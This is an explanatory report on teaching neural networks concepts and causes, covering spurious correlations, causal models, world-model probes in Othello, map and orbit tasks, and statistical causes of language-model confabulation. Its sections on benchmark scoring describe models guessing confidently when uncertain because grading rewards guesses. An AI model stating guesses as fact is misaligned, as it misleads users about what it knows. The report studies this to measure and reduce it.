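# Teaching neural networks concepts and causes: proposals for going beyond statistical pattern matching, and their effect on confabulation

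## What separates a pattern, a concept and a cause

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by giving it examples, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and using an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network predicts well. The right answer is a label such as "cow" for an image classifier, or the next word or piece of a word in an existing text for a language model.

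Between input and output, the network turns each example into a list of numbers called a representation. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, describe it as a numerical summary that "encodes semantically meaningful features" of the data. The features it encodes depend on what lowers the error in training. Critics say that training this way produces statistical pattern matching, meaning prediction from correlations in the training data, whether or not they reflect how the data came about. They want the network to represent concepts and causes, and many of them expect that this would also make it state fewer falsehoods.

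### A classifier that looks at the grass

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a developer trains a network to classify photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

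A numerical example shows why a network would learn to identify cows by the grass around them. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on grass in the first and 90% in the second. If camels are as common as cows and stand on sand in the same proportions, and each country supplies half of the photographs, the rule "green means cow" is right 80% of the time in the first country, 90% in the second and 85% overall. A rule based on the animal's shape might be right 82% of the time in both, since some pictures are blurred. An algorithm that pools the photographs and keeps the rule with fewer errors will then choose the grass rule, even though it would misclassify every cow on a beach.

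Each country in this example is an environment, meaning a setting in which data were gathered and whose correlations may differ from those of other settings. The shape rule is an invariant rule because the relation between shape and label is the same in every environment. The grass rule's accuracy changes from 80% in one country to 90% in the other, but a developer can detect this only by keeping the two sets of photographs separate. Developers commonly shuffle them together, which hides the difference.

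*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports this kind of failure in real systems. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. Those are single pictures chosen as illustrations. The paper also reports error rates on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from the locations in its training data and 41.04% from new locations in the same region.

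The background usually explains only part of the error, though, so the classifier that relies on grass is a simpler case than most. When Beery and colleagues cropped each picture to the animal, the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56%. CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, also does worse on photographs of animals in unusual surroundings, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remains after the background is removed, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces most of the failures to confusion between similar classes.

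### Concepts, latent variables and probes

In this report, a concept is a category or property that applies across many inputs, such as "striped" or "contract law". A classifier with the concept "cow" would apply it to a cow in a pasture, on sand or in a cartoon.

Many of the quantities that shape a photograph are latent variables, meaning that they aren't recorded in the file. For example, the position of a lamp just outside the frame determines where shadows fall, but the file contains only pixels. Moran and Aragam point out that individual pixels have no causal content, since changing one pixel is rarely a meaningful act. A network must therefore represent things such as the lamp, a cow or a field before it can reason about causes in images.

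To find out whether a network represents a concept, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from the network's internal representation. If a probe can recover "cow" from that representation in every kind of landscape, the information is there. A probe alone can't show whether the network uses that information when it answers.

### Two models, one set of observations

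A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) writes each equation as X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for the direct causes of X_i and U_i for the noise, which covers everything unexplained. The sign := means assignment, which runs only from right to left. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this mathematics, explained why the direction matters in an interview with The Peterman Post. An ordinary equation between air pressure and a barometer reading works in both directions, so a robot that had only the equation might adjust the barometer to change tomorrow's weather.

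Take 100 plots of land and three yes-or-no variables: whether the plot belongs to a farm (F), whether it has grass (G), and whether a cow stands on it (C). Half of the plots are farms, and farms have grass while other plots have none, so G := F. Two accounts of the cow are possible:

- Grass draws cows. C := G, except that chance reverses the value on one plot in ten.
- Farmers bring cows. C := F, with the same chance reversals.

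Both models predict the same survey results. Of the 50 farm plots, all grassy, 45 have a cow and 5 do not; of the 50 bare plots, 5 have a stray cow and 45 are empty. A larger survey would only repeat these proportions.

Now suppose somebody lays turf on all 100 plots. This is an intervention: setting or changing a variable from outside rather than observing it. In the model, it replaces the equation for G with G := yes and leaves the other equations alone. If grass draws cows, 90 plots will have a cow. If farmers bring the cows, the number will stay at 50.

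The models also give different answers about what would have happened in the past. If a cow is standing on a grassy farm plot, we can ask whether it would be there if the plot had had no grass. The cow's presence shows that chance did not reverse the value here, and we carry that fact over into the imagined case. The cow would then certainly be absent under the first model and certainly be there under the second.

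| Question | Grass draws cows | Farmers bring cows |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: how many grassy plots have a cow? | 90% | 90% |
| Doing: how many plots have a cow once all have turf? | 90% | 50% |
| Imagining otherwise: would this cow be here without the grass? | No | Yes |

The three rows are the three levels of question that Pearl (2018) calls association, intervention and counterfactuals in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Pearl writes association as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one observes x, and intervention as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that one makes x happen. A counterfactual is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

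The example is extreme because farms and grass coincide perfectly. If some grassy plots lay outside farms, a survey of farms, grass and cows could tell the models apart. If farmers bring the cows, grass makes no difference to where cows are found once we know which plots are farms. A survey that didn't record farms couldn't distinguish the models. Schölkopf and colleagues give a similar example, in which the number of storks predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, the data on storks and births fit all three explanations equally well.

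### Pearl's criticism and what became of it

Pearl's 2018 criticism of machine learning followed from the three levels. A network that fits observed data has only first-level information, no matter how large the data set or how clever the measure of error. From past sales, it can learn that customers who buy toothpaste tend to buy floss, but not what will happen if the shop doubles its price, because customers would respond to the new price in ways that the old sales do not record. Systems that act and record the results are at a higher level. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places ordinary supervised learning at the level of seeing, and multi-armed bandits, which learn by trying out actions and counting the payoffs, at the level of doing.

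Language models challenged this view, as Pearl soon conceded. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview with his co-author, he said he had overlooked that training text "would itself contain causal information". He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on a captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had not fired. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Pearl still maintained that the system had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch on a problem about inoculation with the same structure. He did not report testing the second claim, which concerned a system that is now several generations old.

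The mathematics of Pearl's 2018 argument still holds, but the premise that training data are mere observations has changed. Pearl told The Peterman Post that language models learn from data that physicians and other authors have already interpreted. He proposed a stricter test, in which the system gets raw records of patients, smoking and cancer and some experiments to run, but not the articles. How much causal structure a network absorbs from text is therefore now an empirical question, although his earlier argument had seemed to settle it in advance.

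### The programme of causal representation learning

Most research on causality starts with variables that are already named, such as "smoking" and "cancer". Schölkopf and colleagues observed that a machine given pixels has no such variables, and they proposed a research programme to find them, called causal representation learning. In the university lecture *Causal Representation Learning* (2026), Magliacane splits the work into two tasks: recovering the causal variables from the raw observations, then learning which of them cause which. In the formal set-up of *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), a few latent variables S produce the many observed values X through an unknown function, X = g(S), and the learner has to work backwards from X to S.

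Schölkopf and colleagues argue that causal mechanisms are worth learning because they tend to stay the same when the setting changes. Their example uses weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different numbers of stations at each altitude, so the overall pattern of altitude and temperature differs, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both because the physics is the same. A model trained in one country that stores "temperature given altitude" as a separate part can reuse that part in the other, whereas a model that stores "altitude given temperature" has to relearn it. Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that most small changes in the world similarly disturb only a few mechanisms at a time. If so, a network whose parts match the mechanisms should need few examples to adapt.

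Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) state in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* that a learner cannot recover latent variables together with their causal model from passively observed pixels alone. It needs extra assumptions or richer data, such as pictures taken before and after an intervention, to make the latent variables identifiable. This means that the data and assumptions together determine the variables, except for harmless changes such as order and scale.

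The programme also borrows from psychology. Schölkopf and colleagues point to infants, who understand the physical world in terms of objects that persist and behave consistently, and who reuse that understanding in new tasks. Psychologists who study adult concepts had already faced a version of the cow problem. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others, which suggested that a concept might be a set of commonly shared features. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin objected in 1985 that similarity does not explain what makes a category coherent, and that people rely on theories of how things work. In their best-known example, a man jumps into a swimming pool in his clothes. Onlookers conclude that he is drunk, although few people would list wet clothes as a feature of drunkenness. On this view a concept includes some causal knowledge,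 so a network could not fully learn the concept without that knowledge.

### Confabulation and the hypothesis under test

A confabulation is a fluent statement, presented as fact, that is false or unsupported. Most of the literature calls it a hallucination. The cow classifier makes a simple error of this kind when it labels an empty meadow as containing a cow, and models that generate text about images make the same mistake.

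*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models report an absent object when something that usually accompanies it is in view. The researchers had GPT-4 list such companions for each object, used an object detector to find photographs with and without each companion, and asked five models whether they could see the object, which was in none of the photographs. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini reported the absent object 11.2% of the time with the companion in view and 1.4% without it. For LLaVA, an open model, the figures were 21.8% and 2.7%. These rates are near the models' worst because the researchers kept the most misleading companion for each object.

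Instructions did little to help. On a second set of images, telling three of the models to concentrate on key details and avoid misleading background made false reports more frequent in all three, and LLaVA's rate rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. Asking LLaVA to give a general description first lowered its rate to 5.6%, but it also missed more objects that were there. Hosseini and colleagues then trained what amount to probes on the image encoder of such a model, before any language comes in. Recognising objects there depended on their companions in a similar way, so at least some of the fault lies in the representation.

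That finding makes it plausible that a model which represents concepts and causes will make things up less often. One experiment comes close to testing this directly. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes further training that weakens a model's link between objects and their usual backgrounds. On test images with the object missing, the original model reported it in 56–65% of cases, and the versions given the further training did so in roughly 12–23%. The images were built to provoke the error, so neither range is a good guide to error rates in everyday use. Some answers also got worse, mainly for small, distant or half-hidden objects, where background is useful evidence.

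The hypothesis is about supplying a concept or a cause, which is a bigger achievement than removing a bad correlation. It also couldn't cover every confabulation. A private person's birthday can't be worked out from any concept or cause, so a model that was never given the date can only guess or abstain. Cases like this need a statistical account of confabulation.

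## Which confabulations a better representation could prevent

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in the autumn. The paper traces errors like these to several causes, only some of which involve how a network represents the world.

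### Why generating is harder than judging

The central proof is about base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, not yet to follow instructions. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real text contains many, so real base models should make more errors than the proof requires.

A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does one that recites passages from error-free training text. Both are poor models of language, though, because their output doesn't match the probabilities with which different texts occur. Training pushes a model towards that match, and the proof shows that the match leads to some false statements.

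It works by comparing two tasks. In the first, the model generates statements freely, and err is the share that are false. The second is a test of judgement. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the proportions in which they occur in real text, and half consists of errors picked evenly at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If |E| is the number of possible errors, a statement counts as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of the test that the model gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

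err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The fraction |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures calibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the frequency of those statements in real text.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes that a model can make in the test:

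- It may put a false statement above the threshold. That statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much.
- It may put true statements below the threshold. Suppose these make up 10% of real text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also spends 10% of its output on statements below the threshold. Very little of that output can be true, because the true statements are few and each has a tiny probability. Nearly 10% of the output is therefore false.

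The example of Kalai's birthday shows how tight the inequality can be. Suppose the only possible statements are the 365 that give him a birthday, and the model has no information about which is true, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so all of them count as invalid, including the true one, and the model gets half of the test wrong. The inequality implies that at least 363 in 364 of its statements are false, and the actual figure is 364 in 365.

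Ordinary training keeps δ small. If the total probability of the statements above the threshold were too high or too low, multiplying all their probabilities by one constant would reduce the training error, so a fully trained model should have little of this mismatch left.

### Facts that follow no rule

A birthday is an arbitrary fact, since no pattern in other text reveals it. Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model has missed. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of those that come up in similar text will be new to the model. A calibrated base model still states dates for these, so it gets at least about 20% of birthdays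 wrong. The model may have perfectly memorised the birthdays that appear once, which serve only to estimate how many it hasn't seen.

The share of facts seen once is called the singleton rate, sr. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the bound holds with 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The third term matters in small data sets. It lowers the bound by 12 percentage points at a million examples, but by only half a point at a billion. Countries' capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero. The bound then doesn't imply any errors, and models in fact rarely get them wrong.

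This bound applies to every learning algorithm, including one that recovers all the concepts and causes behind its training text. An unseen birthday is independent of everything in that text, so nothing a network learns from the text can help it guess the date. A good causal model of human births might correctly imply that they are spread fairly evenly over the year, but a network that generates a date from that distribution will still be wrong about 364 times in 365.

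Abstaining can help a model avoid errors. If it outputs "I don't know" where real text would give a date, δ is large and the bound no longer implies that it must err. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question-and-answer database joined to a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" for any other input. To be both useful and truthful, a language model would have to represent which facts it lacks, and researchers have found internal signals of this kind in existing models.

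Researchers can also detect a model's ignorance from outside, by comparing its answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their method samples several answers to one question, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0. Kalai's three different birthdays have an entropy of 1.6 bits, which suggests that the model is guessing. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that this measure detects errors better than the probabilities of individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.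 Semantic entropy can't detect a misconception that the model repeats every time.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested an earlier form of the singleton bound. They took 20,000 true records from a film database, each with an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often each record occurred. They then trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on samples of 5,000. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 80%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to 45%. The 45% rate is compatible with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

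In a second test, Miao and Kearns gave Gemini, Google's language model, a prompt containing made-up statements that it could not have seen before. False output again became more common as the singleton rate rose from 10% to 90%. When they drew the statements' frequencies from a bell curve, the singleton rate stayed between 70% and 90%, and they found no relation between it and false output.

The errors in the bigram results probably have two causes. A bigram model can cross from one film to another through a shared co-star because it cannot represent a film as a unit. Miao and Kearns mention that models that looked further back made fewer false statements, with other factors held constant. Some of the errors therefore came from a weak model, and a better representation prevented them.

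### Rules that the model cannot represent

Kalai and colleagues illustrate such errors with the trigram model, a standard design of the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from the previous two. Take the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind". In both, the model has only "out of" to go on when it chooses the next word, so it is wrong half of the time if the two sentences are equally common. More data would not help. For a question with C possible answers, the bound is

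err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error in the judgement test that any setting of the model's weights can reach. Here C is 2 and opt is 1/2, so err is at least 1/2. A model that represents the subject of the sentence escapes the bound.

Newer models have similar gaps. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. It receives the word as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, and has no direct access to the letters inside a token. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D. Spelling out the word gave it a suitable representation without any special training on concepts.

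Teaching a model concepts and causes could help most with errors of this type, where a rule exists and the model lacks it, and with questions unlike those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues mention "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which a model may get wrong because that form of the question is rare in its training text. A model with a concept of weight that applies to any material should get it right. Concepts and causes could also help with the errors of vision models that reported absent objects because something that usually appears with them was in view.

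Invented references to books and articles are a harder case. Publications tend to appear many times in training text, so the singleton rate should be low, but models are notorious for making them up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that poor representations may be to blame, and observe that a neural network is less reliable here than a database of titles. But the database's advantage is exact memory. A good concept of what papers on learning theory are about would help a model invent a convincing title, but would do little to help it determine whether the paper exists.

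Some errors come from the training text, which repeats misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A causal model might expose a few of these, such as a claim that a drug works through an impossible mechanism, but it would not correct a wrong date that many websites had copied.

### Answers that the model has but does not give

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* that many errors happen even though the right answer is available to the model. They asked nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion weights, 3,000 short factual questions each. For each question, they added up the probabilities, when the model began to answer, of all tokens that could start an accepted form of the right answer. They then counted the wrong answers for which this total was at least 20%.

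These made up 16% of the errors in the smallest models, 41% in the largest Qwen and 47% in the largest Llama. In one example, the right answer was St Basil's Cathedral. The model put about half of the probability on tokens that begin one of the cathedral's names, split among "Saint", "St" and "C", but it picked "Mos", the most likely single token at 31%.

The headline figures overstate how often a model had the answer. In about 80% of these cases, the model's first token fit the right answer and the error came later. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model produces Adam Levine, a high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model favoured Smith, and Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between the two names. The clearer cases, in which the model produced a token that fits none of the right answer's names, rose from 3.3% of errors in the smallest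 Llama to 10.2% in the largest, so size has a real effect, but a much smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

Later training seems to contribute to these errors. In the clearer cases, the probability of the wrong token rose with model size from 31% to 57% in the instruction-tuned Qwen models, but stayed near 30% in the base versions. Teaching the model more about cathedrals would do little to prevent this kind of error. Yeom and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of an answer's different names before choosing, but have not measured how many errors this would correct.

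### Scoring that rewards guesses

Base models confabulate for statistical reasons, and developers train them further partly to stop it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the confabulation that remains after this training to how benchmarks are scored. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

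Their results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show how much depends on willingness to guess:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

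On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini and would rank above it on most leaderboards, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Adding one instruction raises GPT-5-mini's error rate almost to o4-mini's. GPT-5-mini's weights, and therefore everything it has learned about the world, are the same with and without the instruction.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all four ended with negative scores, worse than if they had abstained on every question. Stating the penalty was not enough to make them cautious.

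Current error rates also need careful interpretation. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software, defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers as a share of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. In late 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, had the lowest rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model that small can store comparatively few facts, so it presumably got its low rate by declining to answer.

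Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. About 12% of its answers must therefore have been wrong and 9% partial or missing. That gives a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among those that weren't right, of roughly 57%. The two Gemini models can't have answered much more than 4% of the questions wrongly, but they also answered fewer correctly.

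A model can improve overall while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on this test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It also answered more often when it was uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. Scores have still risen sharply in general. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best net scores were only slightly above zero, and it has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

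### What would count as evidence

A method that supplies concepts or causes could lower the number of false claims just by making a model more reluctant to answer, as the two rows for GPT-5-mini show. Researchers therefore have to compare models at an equal number of claims. For short questions, they can let each model skip the same share of questions, starting with those it is least confident about. For longer text, they have to count the claims, because a biography with ten statements has fewer chances for error than one with thirty.

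The comparison also needs a baseline model with the same size, training text, amount of training and later instruction tuning, because any of these can change how much a model recalls or how readily it guesses. It should also include simple remedies. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Based on their scores, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. This required no new training, so a new representation that takes more work to build should at least do better.

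Finally, the model should generate the claims itself. Testing whether it can tell true statements from false ones is easier, but the inequality implies only that a calibrated model that judges badly must also generate many errors. A model can judge well and still generate many. Suppose a model gives Kalai's true birthday a probability of 50% and divides the rest evenly among the other 364 dates. Only the true date's probability is above the threshold of 1/364, so the model makes no mistakes in the judgement test, yet it states a false birthday half the time.

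## What networks learn from prediction alone

The case for teaching a network concepts and causes rests on the premise that ordinary training does not already teach them. Researchers have tested this premise in small worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a solar system. They train a network only to predict what comes next, then check whether it has learned the structure that produced the data. Many call that structure a world model, although some use the term for a representation of the current state and others for the ability to predict the result of each action.

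### A game board inside a language model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc between itself and another of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legality of a move depends on the colours of discs that may have flipped many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. Each record listed squares as arbitrary tokens, so the network had no information about the shape of the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues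 left out every training game that began with one particular move out of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal representation. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of a network with random weights. This probe was itself a small neural network, which raised the concern that it was working out part of the board state instead of just reading it from the representation. Simpler linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this concern by finding a linear representation of the board in the same network. Linear probes can detect it when they label each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white.

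To find out whether the network uses this representation, Li and colleagues also edited the board. Suppose that the probe reads square E6 as white. They nudged the network's internal numbers, x, until the probe read it as black, using the update

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α is the size of each step. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers would otherwise partly restore the old colour from the record of earlier moves. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, carried out on the network itself, and it shows that the representation helps to cause the predictions.

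The board is a latent variable here because it shaped the data but never appeared in them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched their representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy. Networks can therefore learn more than surface correlations from ordinary prediction, at least in a world this small.

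### Correct directions from an incoherent map

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network has learned to track the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make legal moves more than 99% of the time because a column is rarely full.

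For a harder test, they used the streets of Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, writing each route as a list of directions such as "north, east, east". They trained one network on shortest routes, one on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and one on random wandering. All three were good at navigation. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of start and end points it had not seen in training.

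The new tests compare which continuations the network accepts after different routes. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same directions are possible from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. If two routes lead to different places, some continuation must be possible after only one of them, and the network should accept it only after that route. Vafa and colleagues also simulated detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones.

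| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same place, same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Different places, distinguishing continuations found | 20% | 100% |
| Valid trip without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid trip, 10% chance of a detour at each turn | 8% | 100% |
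| Valid trip, 50% chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 97% |

The upper two rows give the kind of evidence that supported the Othello result, and they show almost no sign of the failures in the rows below. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the directions from the random-route network, the better of the two. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Directions from the true map, with errors added at the same rate, produced a much more accurate drawing, so a few slips in copying a correct map would not explain the result.

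The random-route network was larger than the shortest-route network and had about 40 times as much training text, which could account for some of its advantage. But size and training text probably aren't the main reason, because the network trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-route network and had 14 times as much text as the shortest-route network, yet did no better than the shortest-route network on the tests of coherence.

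The training data had the same effect in Othello. Li and colleagues had trained one network on championship games and another on random games. Vafa and colleagues found that the championship network usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. The network trained on random games passed this test. It also kept playing legally after its moves were forcibly changed, while the championship network failed at once. Experts and taxi drivers encounter few of the possible situations, so a network can predict what they do with rules that work only in those situations. Random moves break the link between a position and what a sensible player would do next, much as a randomized experiment breaks the link between a treatment and the patients who would normally choose it.

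The design of the network also affects what it learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which is mainly about predicting abstract representations, reports substantial gains on the taxi task from using 48 layers instead of 12, with about the same number of weights. The 2024 figures are therefore not a limit on what prediction can teach.

### Orbits without gravity

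Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would go by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity, which also accounts for falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns that law.

The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as sequences of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. They then fine-tuned it, training it further on a small amount of data for a new task, which was to give the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. If the network had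 learned to use this law to predict orbits, it should have needed few examples.

The model predicted forces inaccurately. To find the law behind its predictions, Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law from every sample.

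They applied the same idea to Othello by fine-tuning networks on small tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 out of 1 for giving the same answer to the same board, whether or not it had first learned Othello. Some other types of network did benefit from learning the game first. When asked to reconstruct the board, the networks often got discs wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. This suggests that prediction leads to partial world models because training rewards a network only for distinctions that affect the next token.

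Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the planetary failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. By the end of training, it had learned only roughly which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not compute gravity. Liu and colleagues gave a network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its inputs during training so it would learn to recover from its own small errors.

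Even then, what the network learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (about 0.999), but the ellipse less well. The next position is roughly twice the current one minus the previous one, plus the acceleration multiplied by the square of the time step, so a network given only two positions has to work out the acceleration. A network given a hundred can continue the curve instead.

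The network given more positions also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. As with the cow classifier, the objective was prediction, and the less causal solution predicted better. Liu and colleagues got the force by limiting the network to two positions, a restriction they knew was right from Newton's work. They also relied on probes, so we don't know whether the two-position network would apply the law to a new task.

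### When a world model is unavoidable

Some mathematical results explain why the range of situations matters so much. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that keeps making good decisions after enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment.

The earlier example of the 100 plots shows how the proof works. Either grass draws cows or farmers bring them, and a survey can't settle which. Suppose an agent bets on whether a randomly chosen plot has a cow. Somebody lays turf on every plot and then, with a probability p that the agent knows, removes all the cows. If grass draws cows, the chance of finding one is 0.9 × (1 − p), so a good agent bets on "cow" until p reaches 4/9. If farmers bring cows, the chance is 0.5 × (1 − p), so the agent should bet on "no cow" as soon as p is above zero. An observer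 who sees where the agent changes its bet can therefore work out the effect of turf on cows, which passive observation of the plots could not reveal. Richens and Everitt show that in this way an observer can reconstruct the whole causal model, including the probabilities, for every variable that influences the payoff.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The agent decides well after every local intervention, meaning a change to a variable that ignores the values of the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions. For each change it has a suitable policy.
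- The interventions cover all the relevant variables, including any common causes that the agent can't observe, and each variable has a finite number of values.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its payoff. Placing a bet or labelling a photograph qualifies, but driving a car doesn't.
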